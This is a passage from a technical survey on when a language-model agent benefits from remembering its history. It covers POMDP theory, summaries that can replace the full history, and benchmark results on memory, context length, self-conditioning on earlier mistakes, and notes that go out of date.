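Planning with the full history is no easier in general. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that such planning is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard. But these results concern the worst case. In many partially observable tasks, memoryless policies "can actually perform fairly well", according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*.

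### Windows that reveal the state exactly

The simplest choice between no memory and the full history is a window of recent steps. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines the problems for which such a window works as well as the full history. A POMDP is *m-step decodable* if, in every history that can occur, the last m observations and the actions between them determine the current state. The paper's motivating example is a robot with a camera, which needs to know its speed before it accelerates or brakes. One image may show only the robot's position, but a few recent images show both its position and its speed.

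In an m-step decodable problem, some policy that uses only the window of the last m steps is as good as any policy that uses the whole history. The proof treats each possible window as a state. Since the window determines the true state, it also determines the probabilities of the next observation after each action. The next window is the old one with its oldest step dropped and the new action and observation added. The windows are therefore the states of an MDP, and an MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

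The hidden grid is 2-step decodable wherever the agent still has a choice to make, because the observation before the latest "You moved right" shows whether that was the first move right or the second. If the route began with ten moves to the right, the agent would need its last ten observations to know when to turn down. Those ten would include the opening message before the tenth move but not after it. The agent could instead keep a single number, the count of its moves so far.

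Longer windows can also greatly increase the amount of experience an agent needs to learn an unknown environment by trial and error. Efroni and colleagues prove that this amount can grow as Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, this factor is 64 for m = 3 and about a million for m = 10. They also give an algorithm whose required experience grows at this exponential rate in m but doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, which matters when each observation is an image or a page of text. These results apply to learning from scratch. They don't predict how much a longer prompt will harm the performance of a pretrained language model, which has already learned a lot about shops and kitchens.

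Decodability is a strict requirement. No window of observations satisfies it in the tiger problem, because even twenty agreeing reports leave some doubt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, if an agent sees a mug at step 3 and needs it at step 30, its prompt must include the last 28 observations to contain that sighting.

### Windows that are nearly enough

When observations are noisy, a window may still support decisions that are almost as good as those based on the full history. Golowich and colleagues prove this for problems in which every observation carries some information about the whole state. Formally, there must be a number κ > 0 such that, for any two beliefs b and b′,

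(distance between the observation probabilities under b and b′) ≥ κ × (distance between b and b′)

If two beliefs differ, the observation probabilities they predict must differ by at least κ times the distance between the beliefs. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences between them. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2. In the tiger problem, κ is 0.7 while the agent listens, because a report that is correct with probability 0.85 is equivalent to one that gives the true state 70% of the time and a random one otherwise.

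The proof compares two beliefs about the present. The true belief uses the whole history, while the substitute starts t steps ago with every state equally likely and uses only the actions and observations since then. Applying the same action to both beliefs can't increase the divergence between them under the proof's measure. The next observation reduces the divergence on average, because different beliefs predict different observations, and the actual observation tends to correct the substitute. The result holds only on average because a particular observation can still increase the divergence.

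In the simplified form of their theorem, the expected distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most

n(1 − κ⁴)ᵗ

where n is the number of states. The bound shrinks exponentially with t. With two states and κ = 0.7, it falls below 0.01 after 20 steps. If the reports were correct only 60% of the time, κ would be 0.2 and the same bound would take about 3,300 steps. The actual distance may shrink much faster, but these numbers show how strongly the guarantee depends on the quality of the observations.

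For an episode of H steps, a window of length proportional to log(nH/ε)/κ⁴ is enough for a policy to come within ε of the best expected total reward. Making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed number of steps to the window, while halving κ makes the window sixteen times longer. An earlier analysis proved only that the distance shrinks polynomially. At that rate, the window might have to be longer than the episode to keep the total loss small.

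The condition doesn't restrict the dynamics, but it restricts the observations heavily. There must be at least as many possible observations as states, and even then the condition can fail if every state gives different observation probabilities. Suppose an agent is in one of the four corners of a room, and a sensor reports at random either its north–south position or its east–west position. Each corner gives different probabilities of the four possible reports. But an agent that is equally likely to be in the north-west or south-east corner expects all four reports equally often, and so does an agent that is equally likely to be in the north-east or south-west corner. These beliefs have no corner in common, yet they predict the same observations, so κ is zero.

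Even when the condition holds, finding the near-optimal policy can take more than polynomial time. The algorithm also requires the dynamics and observation probabilities as input. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the approach to agents that must learn them.

Many text environments do not meet the condition. At an empty shelf in ALFWorld, the agent reads the same description whether the mug is in the sink or on the desk, so κ is zero. The theorem applies much better to an agent that keeps receiving noisy readings of the same quantities, such as the load on a server, than to one that has to remember where it saw something.

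### One early clue

Suppose a text game opens with either "The exit is on the left" or "The exit is on the right", with equal probability. The agent then walks down a corridor of identical cells, where its only action is "forward", until it reaches a fork. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns nothing.

With the full history, the agent always wins. If the opening message drops out of the window before the agent reaches the fork, the prompt there is the same in both versions of the game, and any policy, random or deterministic, wins half the time on average. This happens when the corridor has as many cells as the window has steps, so no fixed window works for corridors of every length, even though the agent has to remember only one of two words.

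Later observations never replace the lost clue, because the cells look the same wherever the exit is. A coding agent can have the same problem. It might read early on that a certain folder must stay unchanged, then have to decide where to save a file eighty steps later. A window of the last twenty steps might contain everything else it needs, but not that instruction.

The counterexample works only if the agent cannot pass the clue along. If its window included the model's own replies, the model could keep the clue in the window by repeating "exit on the left" in every reply. The agent would then be using the window to carry a summary.

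### What a summary has to predict

Subramanian and colleagues give conditions under which a summary of the history is good enough to replace it. They call such a summary an *information state*. For every history and every action the agent might take next, it must give the same predictions as the full history for two quantities:

1. the expected immediate reward
2. the probabilities of the summary's own next value

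With these predictions, one can write a Bellman equation over summaries instead of states. The resulting policy is as good as the best policy based on the full history. The belief always meets both conditions, but many problems have simpler summaries that also meet them.

| Problem | A sufficient summary |
|---|---|
| Fully observable problem | The current state |
| The state arrives several steps late | The latest state to arrive and the actions since then |
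| A machine wears out, and inspecting it costs money | The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair, and the time since then |
| The tiger problem | The lead of one side's reports over the other's |

The summary doesn't have to predict everything the agent will see. Suppose a shopping site displays random advertisements that have no effect on the products or the agent's reward. The summary can leave them out, even though it then can't fully predict the next page. Predicting the next observation is sufficient for the second condition if the summary can be updated from its old value, the latest action and the latest observation, but it isn't necessary.

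A window often doesn't meet these conditions. At the fork in the corridor, the expected reward for turning left is 1 or 0 depending on the opening message, but an agent whose window doesn't include the message can only predict 1/2.

Most practical summaries are imperfect, so Subramanian and colleagues also prove how much reward an agent can lose by using one. Let εₜ be the largest error in the predicted reward at step t, over all histories and actions. Let δₜ be the largest error in the probability of any set of possible next summaries. In an episode of T steps, a policy that is optimal according to the summary's predictions falls short of the best history-based policy by at most

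2 [ (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + L (δ₁ + … + δ_{T−1}) ]

Here L is the largest difference between the estimated values of any two summaries at the same step. It measures how much a wrong prediction about the next summary could matter. The factor of 2 arises because errors can make a bad action look better than it is and a good action look worse.

Small errors add up over a long episode. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, success earns 1 at the end, and all values lie between 0 and 1. If the summary predicts rewards perfectly but its other predictions are off by as much as 0.01 at every step, the bound on the loss is 2 × 19 × 0.01 = 0.38. With errors of 0.03, the bound is 1.14, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. For endless problems with discounting, Sinha and Mahajan give a similar bound with the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

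These bounds apply to a policy that makes the best use of the summary's predictions, which a language model might not do. But the two conditions have helped train smaller networks. Sinha and Mahajan describe experiments in which researchers trained recurrent networks, which compress the history into a list of numbers, to make these predictions as well as to earn rewards. The agents did significantly better in the larger and more complicated grid worlds.

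A summary of the past can have a low average prediction error and still lead to bad decisions. In the corridor game, a summary that omits the clue predicts every step before the fork perfectly, but at the fork its predicted reward is off by 1/2. With a corridor of 99 cells, the average error per step is only about 0.005, but the agent loses half of its expected reward.

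## Why history can help even when the whole state is visible

The theorem that makes history redundant in a fully observable problem assumes that the agent knows what its actions do and can work out the best one. A language-model agent in an unfamiliar environment may meet neither condition, so its history can help even if every observation shows the whole state. *TIDE*, for example, reports some gains from memory in BlocksWorld and Sudoku, which it classes as fully observable.

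History can help such an agent learn what its actions do, avoid repeating moves that failed, and reuse reasoning it has already done.

### Learning what the actions do

Suppose an agent in a long row of numbered cells must reach the right-hand end. Each observation gives its current cell. It has two keys, Z and X. One moves it right with probability 0.8 and left otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The agent isn't told which is which.

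The agent starts in cell 5 and presses Z, then X. Here are two of the possible results:

- Z moves it to cell 6, and X moves it back to cell 5.
- Z moves it to cell 4, and X moves it back to cell 5.

In the first case, both moves suggest that Z is the key for going right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of this is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. So pressing Z again would move the agent right with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. In the second case, the same is true of X. The two cases are equally likely and end with the same observation at the same step, so an agent without memory moves right only half the time on average, whatever its policy.

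The two histories are aliased, even though the agent can see exactly where it is. What it lacks is P, the dynamics. One can treat the unknown dynamics as an extra part of the state that never changes, which turns the problem into a POMDP. Michael Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Learning* (2002), studies this kind of problem under the name *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent's belief b gives the probability of each candidate set of dynamics, and the Bellman equation becomes

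v(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P_b(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′, b′) ]

Here P_b is the transition probability averaged over the candidates, weighted by b, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees its action lead from s to s′. Because b comes from past transitions, the agent has to remember those transitions or a summary of them.

The summary can be short. In a common version of the problem, the agent needs only a count of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. In the example with two keys, it needs only the number of moves that favoured Z as the key for going right minus the number that favoured X. Each extra move in favour of Z multiplies the odds that Z moves right by four, so a lead of four moves raises the probability above 0.99. At that point, the note "Z moves right" is almost as useful as the whole history.

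The equation also gives the agent a reason to experiment. Suppose one key moves right with a known probability of 0.6, while the other's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The unfamiliar key averages 0.5, so with one press left the agent should use the familiar one. With two presses left, it should try the unfamiliar key first, then press it again if it worked and switch if it didn't. This gives 1.21 moves to the right on average, compared with 1.20 for pressing the familiar key twice.

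Matchstick Rotation, the *VisGym* task that hides how far each command moves a matchstick, is a task of this kind, as is using a poorly documented software tool. If the prompt fully explains the rules, or the model knows them from training, the history adds little in this way.

### Not knowing which environment this is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, applied similar reasoning to agents that meet new environments after training. Each environment is an MDP, so its state is visible. But the training data D leaves the agent unsure which MDP it now faces. If P(M | D) is the probability that it faces M, the agent should choose the policy π that maximises

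Σ_M P(M | D) × (expected reward of π in M)

Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, because the agent's lack of knowledge makes it partially observable. Each M on its own has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, but the best policy for the whole mixture may need one or the other.

A guessing game illustrates why history can help even when the whole state is visible. The agent has to name what a picture shows, and after a wrong guess it sees the same picture again. An agent that recognised every picture would need no memory, but one that is unsure should remember its wrong guesses so that it can try something else.

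A Sudoku puzzle with known rules is not strictly an epistemic POMDP, because a perfect reasoner could work out the answer from the grid and the rules. But a model that can't work out the answer is in much the same position as the guesser, since it can see everything relevant and still not know what to do.

### Ruling out moves that failed

Suppose an agent has five options, of which one is correct, and a wrong choice leaves the state unchanged. After a wrong choice, the agent sees the same observation as before. If it has no memory and always takes the option it ranks highest, it will repeat the wrong choice and never succeed.

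Choosing at random helps an agent that has no memory. If it picks each of the five options with equal probability on every try, it succeeds within five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. An agent that remembers which options failed and avoids them always succeeds within five tries.

A language model's behaviour often falls between that of the greedy agent and the random one. For example, it might choose one wrong option with probability 0.6 and each of the other four options with probability 0.1.

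| Agent | Chance of success within five tries |
|---|---|
| Always chooses its wrong favourite | 0 |
| Chooses its wrong favourite 60% of the time | 0.41 |
| Chooses uniformly at random | 0.67 |
| Starts with any of these preferences but rules out failed options | 1 |

The agent with the 60% favourite needs ten tries on average without memory. If it rules out failed options and keeps its relative preferences among the rest, it needs about 3.4.

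This is consistent with the theorem, because the optimal memoryless policy picks the correct option on the first try. Memory helps here only because the agent's policy is wrong. A builder could get the same benefit without history by adding a list of failed moves to the observation.

When actions are unreliable, a failed move is weaker evidence that the chosen option is wrong. If the correct option works only 80% of the time and all five options start out equally likely, one failure lowers the probability that the chosen option is correct from 0.20 to about 0.05. An agent that ruled it out would sometimes discard the correct option.

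### Reusing earlier reasoning

The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to choose an action, since the agent only has to look the action up in the optimal policy's table. A language model has to work out its action, and if the program running it deletes the reasoning after each step, the model has to start again at the next one.

In Sudoku, for example, an agent may deduce that two cells in a row must contain 3 and 7 in some order. This doesn't let it fill in either cell, so the deduction doesn't appear on the grid. Human players often write such deductions in the margins of the cells. An agent that loses them has to find them again, which takes more computation and gives it another chance to make a mistake.

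Remembering a plan can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose a puzzle needs 20 moves in a fixed order, any wrong move is fatal, and the model finds the correct plan 95% of the time. If it plans once and follows the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.95. If it replans before every move, and its errors are independent and each lead to a wrong move, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. When mistakes are reversible, however, replanning has an advantage because the agent may notice an error that it would have repeated by following the old plan.

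Stored plans are also less useful in games with random events. A plan for stacking blocks remains valid as long as every move works, but in a game where a new piece appears in a random place after each move, even a good plan may soon be out of date.

### 2048 and other games with added memory

The game 2048 is a good test of these ideas. The player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid, and two equal tiles merge when they collide. After a move that shifts tiles, a new 2 or 4 appears in a random empty cell. If a move would shift no tiles, the board stays unchanged. The board shows everything the player needs to choose the next move.

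*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark built from well-known video games, tests models on 2048 with and without a memory module. The module adds recent boards, moves and rewards to the prompt, and a short written reflection on the latest move. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, report the same results, plus results for two more games. To isolate the effect of memory, the table below compares scores without and with the module when the model receives the board as text. Each score is the average of three runs.

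| Model | 2048 | Candy Crush | Sokoban | Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 117.0 → 120.6 | 32.0 → 487.3 | 5.3 → 5.3 | 38.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 117.4 → 117.3 | 386.7 → 416.3 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 21.3 → 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 115.3 → 113.3 | 270.3 → 484.0 | 0.7 → 2.3 | 20.0 → 16.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 → 106.0 | 110.0 → 128.7 | 0 → 0 | 8.7 → 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 → 108.2 | 10.7 → 106.0 | 0 → 0 | 14.3 → 14.7 |
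| GPT-4o | 73.3 → 106.7 | 78.3 → 147.3 | 0 → 0 | 18.0 → 14.0 |
| Random play | 100.4 | 116.5 | 0 | 10.2 |

(For GPT-4o on Tetris with memory, the comparison printed by Zhang and colleagues repeats the model's 2048 score, evidently by mistake. The 14.0 comes from their main results.)

The 2048 score is logarithmic, so a ten-point gain means the total value of merged tiles doubles. Memory raised the scores of Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o by 32 to 42 points, which means their totals were between nine and eighteen times as large.

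Without memory, these three models did much worse than random play. A bad player that varies its moves should do about as well as a random one, but Zhang and colleagues explain that models without built-in reasoning tend to repeat invalid moves. Their version of the game ends after ten turns in a row without a change to the board. A random player rarely gets stuck for that long, but a model that keeps choosing the same invalid move soon loses.

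With memory, the three models scored only six to eight points above random play. Memory apparently stopped them from getting stuck but didn't make them good at 2048. The other three models, which reason at length before answering, scored well above random play even without memory. Adding memory changed their scores by less than four points, which is within the variation between runs.

In Candy Crush, the player has 50 moves to line up matching candies by swapping neighbouring ones. All six models scored higher with memory. Under the usual rules, a swap that lines up nothing leaves the board unchanged, so a player without memory can waste many moves on the same bad swap. Scores varied a lot between runs, but o4-mini's rise from 32 to 487 is too large to dismiss as noise.

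Memory had mixed effects in Sokoban and Tetris. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can trap a box permanently. In Tetris, a badly placed piece stays on the board. Remembering such a mistake doesn't give the player another try from the same position. The results across the four games therefore roughly fit the idea that memory mainly helped models avoid repeating failed moves. The fit is only rough because a Sokoban player can also waste moves by walking into a wall.

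These experiments don't separate the effect of raw history from that of written reflections. According to *LMGAME-BENCH*, OpenAI's o3, the strongest player in the study, wrote the reflections. Weaker models may therefore have benefited from its advice as well as from the record of their own moves. In one sample reflection, o3 recommends sliding tiles right and down and avoiding "up" unless desperate. Zhang and colleagues also include reflections by GPT-4o, which makes it less clear which model's advice each player received.

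### Reflections and plans without more raw history

*ORAK* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, tested written reflections and plans separately. In the reflection module, the model criticises its last action. In an example from Super Mario, Mario's position is the same before and after a jump, so the model concludes that bricks are blocking him and that he should jump higher. In the planning module, the model sets its next subtask.

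Their simplest 2048 agent, which they call "zero-shot", has neither module. It still has some memory, because its prompt contains the previous board and the last move as well as the current board. The comparison therefore measures what reflections and plans add to one step of raw history. A score of 100 corresponds to 20,000 points, roughly what a player has on reaching the 2048 tile.

| Added modules | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
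|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 3.5 | not reported |
| Planning | 0.1 | 6.0 | not reported |
| Both | 0.1 | 7.0 | 17.6 |

Random play scored 5.5. The modules made no clear difference to GPT-4o, whose scores with both modules had a standard deviation of 5.7. The reasoning model o3-mini scored lower with both modules than with neither. Park and colleagues suggest that o3-mini already reflects and plans within each response, so the extra text is redundant or passes on mistakes. But each average comes from only five runs, so the gap could be due to chance.

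The result for Llama 3.2 3B shows that a single step of history may help very little. Park and colleagues found that the small open models kept repeating a move that shifted no tiles, although the prompt included the identical boards from before and after the move. An agent that compared the boards would know to try a different move.

The prompt may make this worse. After a second dead move in the same direction, the previous board, last move and current board are the same as they were one turn earlier, so the model receives the same prompt again. The researchers ran the small models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output every time, so an identical prompt should produce an identical move. The game ends after five dead moves in a row. A longer history would at least change the prompt each turn, which might break the loop even if the model learned nothing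 from its failures.

Without memory, GPT-4o scored far below random play in *LMGAME-BENCH*, but with memory it scored slightly above. In *ORAK*, where it saw one previous step and no reflections, it matched random play. One step of raw history may therefore have been enough for this model to avoid most dead ends. The comparison is loose, however, because the prompts also differ. The *ORAK* prompt states explicitly that the game ignores a move that shifts nothing.

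Better evidence for the value of plans comes from Stardew Valley, a farming game in which the agent has 13 in-game days to earn money from crops. The game description lists the player's location, energy and inventory, the condition of the crops and soil, the date and the weather, so it appears to show most of the state. GPT-4o averaged 34.5 without modules, 54.9 with planning, and 81.4 with planning and reflection. A stored plan should be useful because planting, watering and harvesting take many steps. But the modules also give the model more chances to think at each step, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from that or from remembering the plan.

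Newer models have surpassed the ones tested in both benchmarks and may get stuck less often. The 2048 results also don't show whether history helps an agent learn unknown rules, because the prompts explain how the game works.

### Working out how another program behaves

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) studies a task in which the agent does have to discover an unknown rule. A hidden program plays a game, and the agent has to write code that behaves the same way. The task uses 75 hidden programs across five games, including poker and a snake game. In each of five rounds, the agent receives records of the hidden program playing against 20 opponents. The agent can also write up to five opponents of its own to see how the program responds.

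The score compares the actions that the agent's code and the hidden program choose in the same situations. It equals 1 − D_min/D₀, where D₀ is the average difference for the simple starting code and D_min is the average difference for the agent's best attempt. A score of 100% means that the best attempt chose the same actions as the hidden program in all of these situations.

The researchers compared agents that kept their conversation history across rounds with agents that lost it after each round.

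| Model | History cleared each round | History kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 30.8% | 33.8% |

All four models did better with their history, by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points. The differences are small, and scores in three of the five games varied a lot when the researchers repeated runs with another model. If history had no effect, all four models would still do better with it by chance about one time in sixteen.

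The agents in both conditions could also pass their own notes from one round to the next. The comparison therefore measures what the conversation history adds to those notes, and an agent with no memory at all might do much worse. For the agents with history, the program shortened older observations by fixed rules, which cut costs by 11 to 22% with no measurable loss in performance.

This is only indirect evidence about agents that don't know how their actions work. If the agent were playing against the hidden program, the program's policy would be part of the unknown dynamics, because its replies would help determine the result of each move. Here, the agent instead writes an imitation of the program. Past games are evidence about a fixed rule in both cases, but this task has no fully visible state from which a well-informed agent could choose its next move.

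The conversation could also have helped by recording failed attempts. In one snake game, GPT-5 saw that its code had become less accurate and suspected its most recent change. An agent without its history would need a note about that change to suspect it.

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions could replace the raw game records. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the descriptions, inferring the hidden program's rules from examples where the agent's code had chosen a different action from the program. GPT-5 agents that could not write their own opponents ended with an average difference from the hidden program of 0.16 using raw records and 0.17 using descriptions (lower is better). For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.23 and 0.35. DeepSeek v4 Pro did better with descriptions in the four games where it produced valid code from them, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.29 from raw records.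 The descriptions left out details that some models could use, but they spared the models from finding the patterns themselves.

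## How a long history misleads an agent or goes unused

A perfect reasoner in a fixed environment never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A language model generates a likely continuation of its prompt rather than calculating the expected reward of each action and picking the best one. Any text in the prompt can affect that continuation, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Researchers have traced the resulting harm to the length of the history, mistakes in it, outdated notes and, in games with other players, records of past betrayals. Observability determines whether the history contains information the agent needs, but it is much less useful for predicting these harms.

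### Length and irrelevant text

Testing whether length alone does harm requires lengthening the prompt without making the needed facts harder to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the facts and the question and put filler between them. The problems came from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, plus an exercise in adding up three of fifty listed numbers.

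They also asked the models to recite each problem word for word. With prompts of about 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short prompts. Yet its accuracy in answering these problems fell by 24.2%.

The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. The researchers therefore replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell, even when the blank space came first and the facts were right next to the question. In the most extreme version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The model then processed the same words as in the short problem, but with a gap of 30,000 positions between the facts and the question.

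| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap → gap | Mistral-7B, no gap → gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Those two models are small and old. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did much better with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the word problems and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the word problems.

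Du and colleagues also found that it helps to have the model copy out the relevant facts, then start a new prompt that contains only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's score on the word problems from 35.5 to 66.7. The method works only if the model can find the relevant facts.

Newer models that reason at length before answering have a different weakness. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, each under several conditions. In one, a long passage of Shakespeare came before the problem. In another, the model had answered an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, which is closer to an agent's situation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the change in average reasoning length compared with the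 problem alone.

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 (−43%) | 67.0 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 (−32%) | 71.0 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 (−51%) | 69.3 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 (−14%) | 82.5 (−6%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 (−21%) | 72.8 (+3%) |

The Shakespeare passage did not confuse the models. In the reasoning that the researchers read, Qwen3-32B identified the passage as irrelevant and moved on. The model took nearly as long as usual to reach a first answer, then did much less checking.

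To confirm that the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less than half as often and reported higher confidence in the same partial solutions.

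Less checking doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned 74% less after an unrelated problem but lost only about one point. In a separate test on 30 of the mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on those of medium and high difficulty. Asking for maximum effort made some models reason slightly longer, but the irrelevant text still shortened reasoning by about as much as before.

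Broader tests show that models differ in how much they lose as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model loses 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and one loses nothing. *ATLAS* (2026) tests models at up to a million tokens and finds that reasoning models decline less, in relative terms, than others. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models of early 2026 do well on some basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but that performance collapses as the tasks get harder. These benchmarks can't separate the effect of length from that of having to find facts in a long text.

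*FronTalk* (2026) is closer to agent work: a model builds a web page over many turns of conversation, with prompts that can exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well, but Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate dropped sharply in later turns. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude did better with a smaller context window, but still well below its single-turn performance.

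Observability predicts whether the history has any benefit, but not how much its length harms the agent, since a page of irrelevant text is just as long in a fully observable task as in a partially observable one. If the current observation shows everything and the agent already knows the rules, even a small loss in performance from the added length can make the history do more harm than good. An agent looking for a mug it can't currently see may need the history despite a larger loss.

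### Continuing one's own mistakes

An agent's history also contains its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether these mistakes lead to more. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

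They didn't keep this up. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would make no mistakes over 15 turns in about 86% of runs (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86).

Two explanations were possible: the prompt gets longer with every turn, and it accumulates wrong totals. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. A model got credit for correctly updating the previous total even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake couldn't lower the score just by carrying over. If the history gave 40 where the true total was 45 and the next number was 7, 47 counted as correct.

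Both explanations were correct. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which shows the effect of length. With more mistakes in the history, their accuracy on turn 100 fell further. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse as the share of mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes "self-conditioning". A model learns in training to produce the likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

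Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the program deletes the models' earlier reasoning, which makes each turn more independent of the previous ones. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Telling them to recheck their earlier totals didn't either, and it used up the context window faster and introduced new arithmetic errors.

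Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer as the researchers reduced the number of recent turns in its prompt. The agent needs only the last total and the new word for this task, so older turns add nothing.

A record of mistakes causes more mistakes in the running-total task, but in 2048 it helped models stop repeating invalid moves. One likely reason for the difference is feedback. An unchanged board in 2048 shows that a move failed, while nothing in the running-total task marks a wrong total as wrong, so it looks like any other example of how to answer. If this is right, a builder who keeps failed steps in the prompt should also keep the evidence that they failed. Feedback may not be enough for a weak model, since some small models in *ORAK* repeated a move that did nothing even though they could see the unchanged board.

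Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using a public collection of failed agent runs with notes on what went wrong. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because, as the researchers note, it is hard to say which steps were correct in such tasks, and because an agent may also repeat itself when it has no better idea. *TIDE* measures such loops directly.

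The running-total task is partially observable because the new message doesn't contain the total. The agent therefore needs some history, as the rule implies, and analysis of the task shows that one step is enough. But knowing that the task is partially observable isn't enough to predict that the other 98 steps will do harm, because that depends on how many mistakes they contain and whether the model reasons before it answers.

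### Notes that go out of date

A correct note can also become wrong if the world changes after the agent writes it. To study this, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

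The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file. It reports which file it switched, but not whether the file is now locked. If beta.log starts out unlocked, it is locked after one such report about it and unlocked again after two. The current observation therefore omits part of the state, which the agent can always work out from the history. A sufficient summary of that history needs only one bit per file to track the locks.

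Reasoning might help an agent work out the state when it needs it, or it might leave notes the agent can use later. To separate these two effects, the researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier output stayed in the prompt: only the commands, the commands and the model's short replies, or the commands, replies and reasoning. The observations always stayed in the prompt.

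The main measure was the violation rate, the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder that targeted a locked one. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text the program kept. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning afresh at each step reduced the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the earlier reasoning reduced it by only another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

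Earlier reasoning mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven lock changes, Qwen3-8B's violation rates were:

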